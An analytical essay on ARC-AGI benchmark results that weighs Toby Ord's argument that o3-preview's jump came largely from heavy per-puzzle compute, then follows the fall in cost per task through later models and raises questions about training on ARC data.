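On its best setting, o1 had solved about a third of the semi-private puzzles. About three months after OpenAI introduced the o1 series, o3-preview solved 87.5%. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025), Toby Ord argued that the jump from 32% to 88%, which many people took as three months of progress, came partly from a better model and partly from spending far more on each puzzle. He added that ARC Prize's chart made it hard to tell how much came from each.

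### Ord's argument

The chart plots score against cost per task on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost. This makes o3-preview look fairly close to o1 in cost, although its high-compute run used about 2,600 times as many tokens per task as o1's high setting (calculated from ARC Prize's token counts). ARC Prize never ran the two models at the same cost, so nobody could tell what o1 would have scored with o3-preview's budget.

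Ord also warned that a straight line on such a chart is less impressive than it looks, because it shows only logarithmic returns, which brute force can also produce. He cited *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. The models' scores also rose in nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but OpenAI's charts couldn't confirm this. He would have been more impressed by a model whose score climbed faster with spending than its predecessor's, or levelled off at a higher point. To show either, OpenAI would have had to publish results for both models at overlapping costs.

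Ord then estimated how long the high-compute score would take to become affordable. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about 3 each year and cheaper hardware by 1.4, or roughly 4 together. Ord compared o3-preview's cost of about $3,000 per puzzle with the $3 he thought an untrained person would charge. At a factor of 4 a year, that thousandfold gap would take five years to close. He concluded that OpenAI had shown the performance that $3 per puzzle should buy in 2030, and guessed that AI would score above 88% at human cost in less than six years.

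In April 2025, the price of $200 per task put o3-preview barely above the o1 trend, and Ord added that its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the remaining gap. The current estimate is $27, close to the original $20, so his main reason for being less impressed by o3-preview mostly no longer applies.

The o1 trend is too uncertain, though, to show whether o3-preview scored higher than o1 would have at the same cost. o1's settings cover only a threefold range of tokens, and o3-preview's low-compute run, at $27, cost about 20 times as much as the highest o1 setting. A straight line extended that far predicts about 50% from the o1 scores on the livestream chart, but about 73% from the scores that ARC Prize published a month later. o3-preview's 75.7% is far above the first prediction and roughly equal to the second. At $200, the same lines predict 63% and 99%. These rough calculations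 assume that o1 used the same number of tokens in both sets of results.

A table ARC Prize published in March 2025 comes closer to the comparison Ord wanted. It lists o1-pro and o3-preview's low-compute configuration at $200 per task each, with scores of about 50% and 75.7%. That would be a gain of about 26 points at equal cost, but ARC Prize marked o1-pro's cost as an estimate based on partial results, and only o3-preview had the ARC training.

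Chollet was making a different comparison when he wrote in ARC Prize's report that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". He meant that training larger models of the old kind would not have been enough, and that progress required a new idea. This is compatible with Ord's argument, because o1 already used the new idea and Ord was asking how much o3-preview added to o1. If Chollet's claim also covers compute spent on answering, it is only partly right, because Greenblatt's program-writing system raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, though that is still far below o3-preview's 75.7%.

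We can also compare what an AI system costs with what a person would charge for the same work. AI systems can become more expensive to run because they take on bigger jobs, for which people would also charge more, or because they use more compute on the same job. Only the second raises AI's cost relative to human labor. The ARC puzzles stayed the same, so all of o3-preview's extra cost came from using more compute on the same job. If a person costs $5 per puzzle, o1 on its high setting cost about a quarter as much, o3-preview's low-compute run about five times as much, and its high-compute run about 900 times as much. A developer can't raise scores this way many times and still have a product that anyone would buy.

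### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 tasks. In April 2025, ARC Prize instead described this as "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and Ord wrote that it was 75% of the public test set.

The wording matters because the training set and the public evaluation set have 400 tasks each. If OpenAI trained on 600 of these 800 tasks, at least 200 were evaluation tasks, and o3-preview's public scores would be inflated. The scores make this unlikely. If the model had memorized 200 evaluation tasks, its public score of 82.8% would mean it solved only about 66% of the other 200. That is lower than its 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, which seem to be harder. The original wording is probably accurate. Either way, the main scores are unaffected, because the semi-private tasks were unpublished.

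ARC Prize allows this training and provides the public training set for it. Its tasks are meant to teach the basic concepts that the puzzles rely on, such as objects, simple shapes and counting. ARC Prize compares working through the training set to learning the symbols of grade-school mathematics, and working through the evaluation set to solving algebra equations with them.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training on ARC tasks helped. OpenAI has not released an ablation, which would compare the model's scores with those of an otherwise identical model trained without the ARC tasks. ARC Prize last revised its report on o3-preview in December 2025 and still says there that it has not tested a version without the ARC training.

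### The o3 that OpenAI released

The released o3 is the nearest substitute for that test, but it differs from o3-preview in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training. It is a different model with less compute available, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had no direct training on ARC. Its training data probably still included some of the public puzzles from the web. It could also take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products.

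In April 2025, the released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 tasks, and the rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, and the missing tasks tended to be ones o3 also failed at lower effort.

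The complete results, in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, came out in June 2025 and show that this caution was justified:

| Model | Semi-private score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| o3-pro, high effort | 59.3% | $4.16 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 58.7% | $0.41 |

o3-pro cost eight times as much as o3 and did no better, since a difference of 1.5 points on 100 tasks means nothing. Both were about 15 points below o3-preview's low-compute score. They also used much less compute. At OpenAI's reduced price of $8 per million tokens, $0.50 buys about 60,000 tokens, roughly as many as a single o3-preview sample, and the low-compute run took six samples per puzzle. The missing points could be due to fewer samples, to the lack of ARC training or to the change of model.

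The released o3 is better evidence of progress since o1 than o3-preview was. It scored 60.8% at $0.50 per task, while o1's high setting scored 35% at $1.31. Before OpenAI cut the price, o3 would have cost about $2.50 per task, roughly twice as much as o1. Doubling the cost added about 9 points on o1's trend, but o3 scored 26 points higher. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had already matched o1's 35% in March for $0.41. Ord said that o3-mini impressed him more than o3-preview because it clearly broke the trend with about a thousandth of the compute. When o3 was released, he estimated that its medium setting achieved about half the gain from o1 to o3-preview, and he was impressed by how much cheaper it was.

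### The price of a comparable score

The first model in these results to match o3-preview's 87.5% was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a year after the original test. It scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, which ARC Prize called a "~390X efficiency improvement in one year" in an announcement that Willison (2025) quotes in *GPT-5.2*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026 with 98% at $0.52 per task, according to an ARC Prize post that Mowshowitz reprints in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The cheapest comparable score is 89% at $0.02 per task, which ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports for a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 31 July 2026.

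How far the price fell depends on which stand-in price one uses for o3-preview's high-compute run. The last three columns divide each of its estimated costs by the newer model's cost:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Price fall from $3,420 (o1's price) | From $4,560 (o3-pro's price) | From $34,200 (o1-pro's price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 290-fold | 390-fold | 2,900-fold |
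| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 6,600-fold | 8,800-fold | 66,000-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89% | $0.02 | 170,000-fold | 230,000-fold | 1.7 million-fold |

The DeepSeek figures are especially rough, because a cost that rounds to two cents could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents.

The estimated gain depends more on which run is used as the baseline than on which price is used. ARC Prize calculated its 390-fold gain from the high-compute run, which used 1,024 samples per puzzle. Compared with the low-compute run at $27 per puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro cost a bit less than half as much and scored about 15 points higher. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether 100 samples would have been enough to reach 87.5%, but if they would, the 390-fold gain shrinks to about 40-fold.

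Comparing token counts avoids using o3-pro's prices as a stand-in for o3-preview's. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $168 per million output tokens, so its $11.64 per puzzle covers at most about 69,000 tokens. That is about 1/820 of the 57 million that o3-preview used per puzzle. Token use fell more than cost because each GPT-5.2 Pro token cost about twice as much as an o3-pro token. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may run parallel attempts for its pro models that aren't included in the billed tokens.

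Ord's forecast of "less than 6 years" came true after about 13 months, when Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 88% by 10 points at about a tenth of the $5 that Chollet said a person would cost. But Ord had also written that "we're talking years", and his method was far too pessimistic. It assumed that costs fall by a factor of 4 each year, or about 4.5-fold in 13 months. Measured from his figure of $3,000, they fell nearly 6,000-fold.

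Part of Ord's error was in the rate, because Epoch AI's figure for algorithms described savings in training. Ord had warned that savings in running a model might be faster or slower. His starting point was probably a larger source of error. A single o3-preview sample cost about $3.40 at o1's price, close to Ord's figure for a person. Nearly all of the thousandfold gap came from repeating the attempt 1,024 times, so a model that was as accurate on its first try would have closed it immediately. Chollet's vaguer prediction, that AI would compete with people on cost "within a fairly short timeline", held up better.

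Ord was right that the jump was not simply three months of progress, since a score above 88% at human cost took another 14 months. Later gains did not come from higher spending relative to people, because between December 2024 and February 2026 the best score rose by about 10 points while its cost per task fell from about 900 times the human cost to a tenth of it.

### Have newer models seen too many ARC puzzles?

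Some of this fall in price may be specific to ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that models can now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without having seen the hidden tasks. The hidden tasks resemble the public ones, so a model trained on enough public ARC data may become good at this kind of puzzle in particular.

In late 2025, ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google system, with a prompt that contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data, but could not tell whether Google had done this on purpose or how many points it added to the score.

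Knowing the colour code doesn't help much with finding a rule, and exposure to ARC data was not enough for earlier models. GPT-4o scored only 5% even though it may have seen solutions to the public tasks. But newer developers could do much more than expose a model to existing ARC data. The team that won the 2025 Kaggle competition relied heavily on synthetic training puzzles, and an AI company could produce far more of them.

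o3-preview had ARC training too, so the comparison with later models is not between a contaminated group and a clean one. The later models may just have had more of it. The fall in price for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is real either way, but it would be risky to assume that the price of reasoning in general fell as fast.

### Harder puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. In March 2025, ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% on it in the low-compute configuration, and perhaps 15% to 20% in the high-compute one, at thousands of dollars per task. It based these estimates on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles reused in the new test. The released o3 scored 6.5% at high effort in June, and the best model in that round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, scored 8.6%.

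Newer models surpassed these scores within about a year. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026 at $0.96 per task, well above the 60% average of the people ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% in July. DeepSeek's two-cent model scored 61.4% at four cents per task. That score is about three times what ARC Prize had thought o3-preview might achieve for thousands of dollars.

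Small teams also caught up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four entries in that year's Kaggle competition passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and that the winner reached 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. These programs run offline, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the scores, but the teams built them for ARC puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% when the test software preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software.
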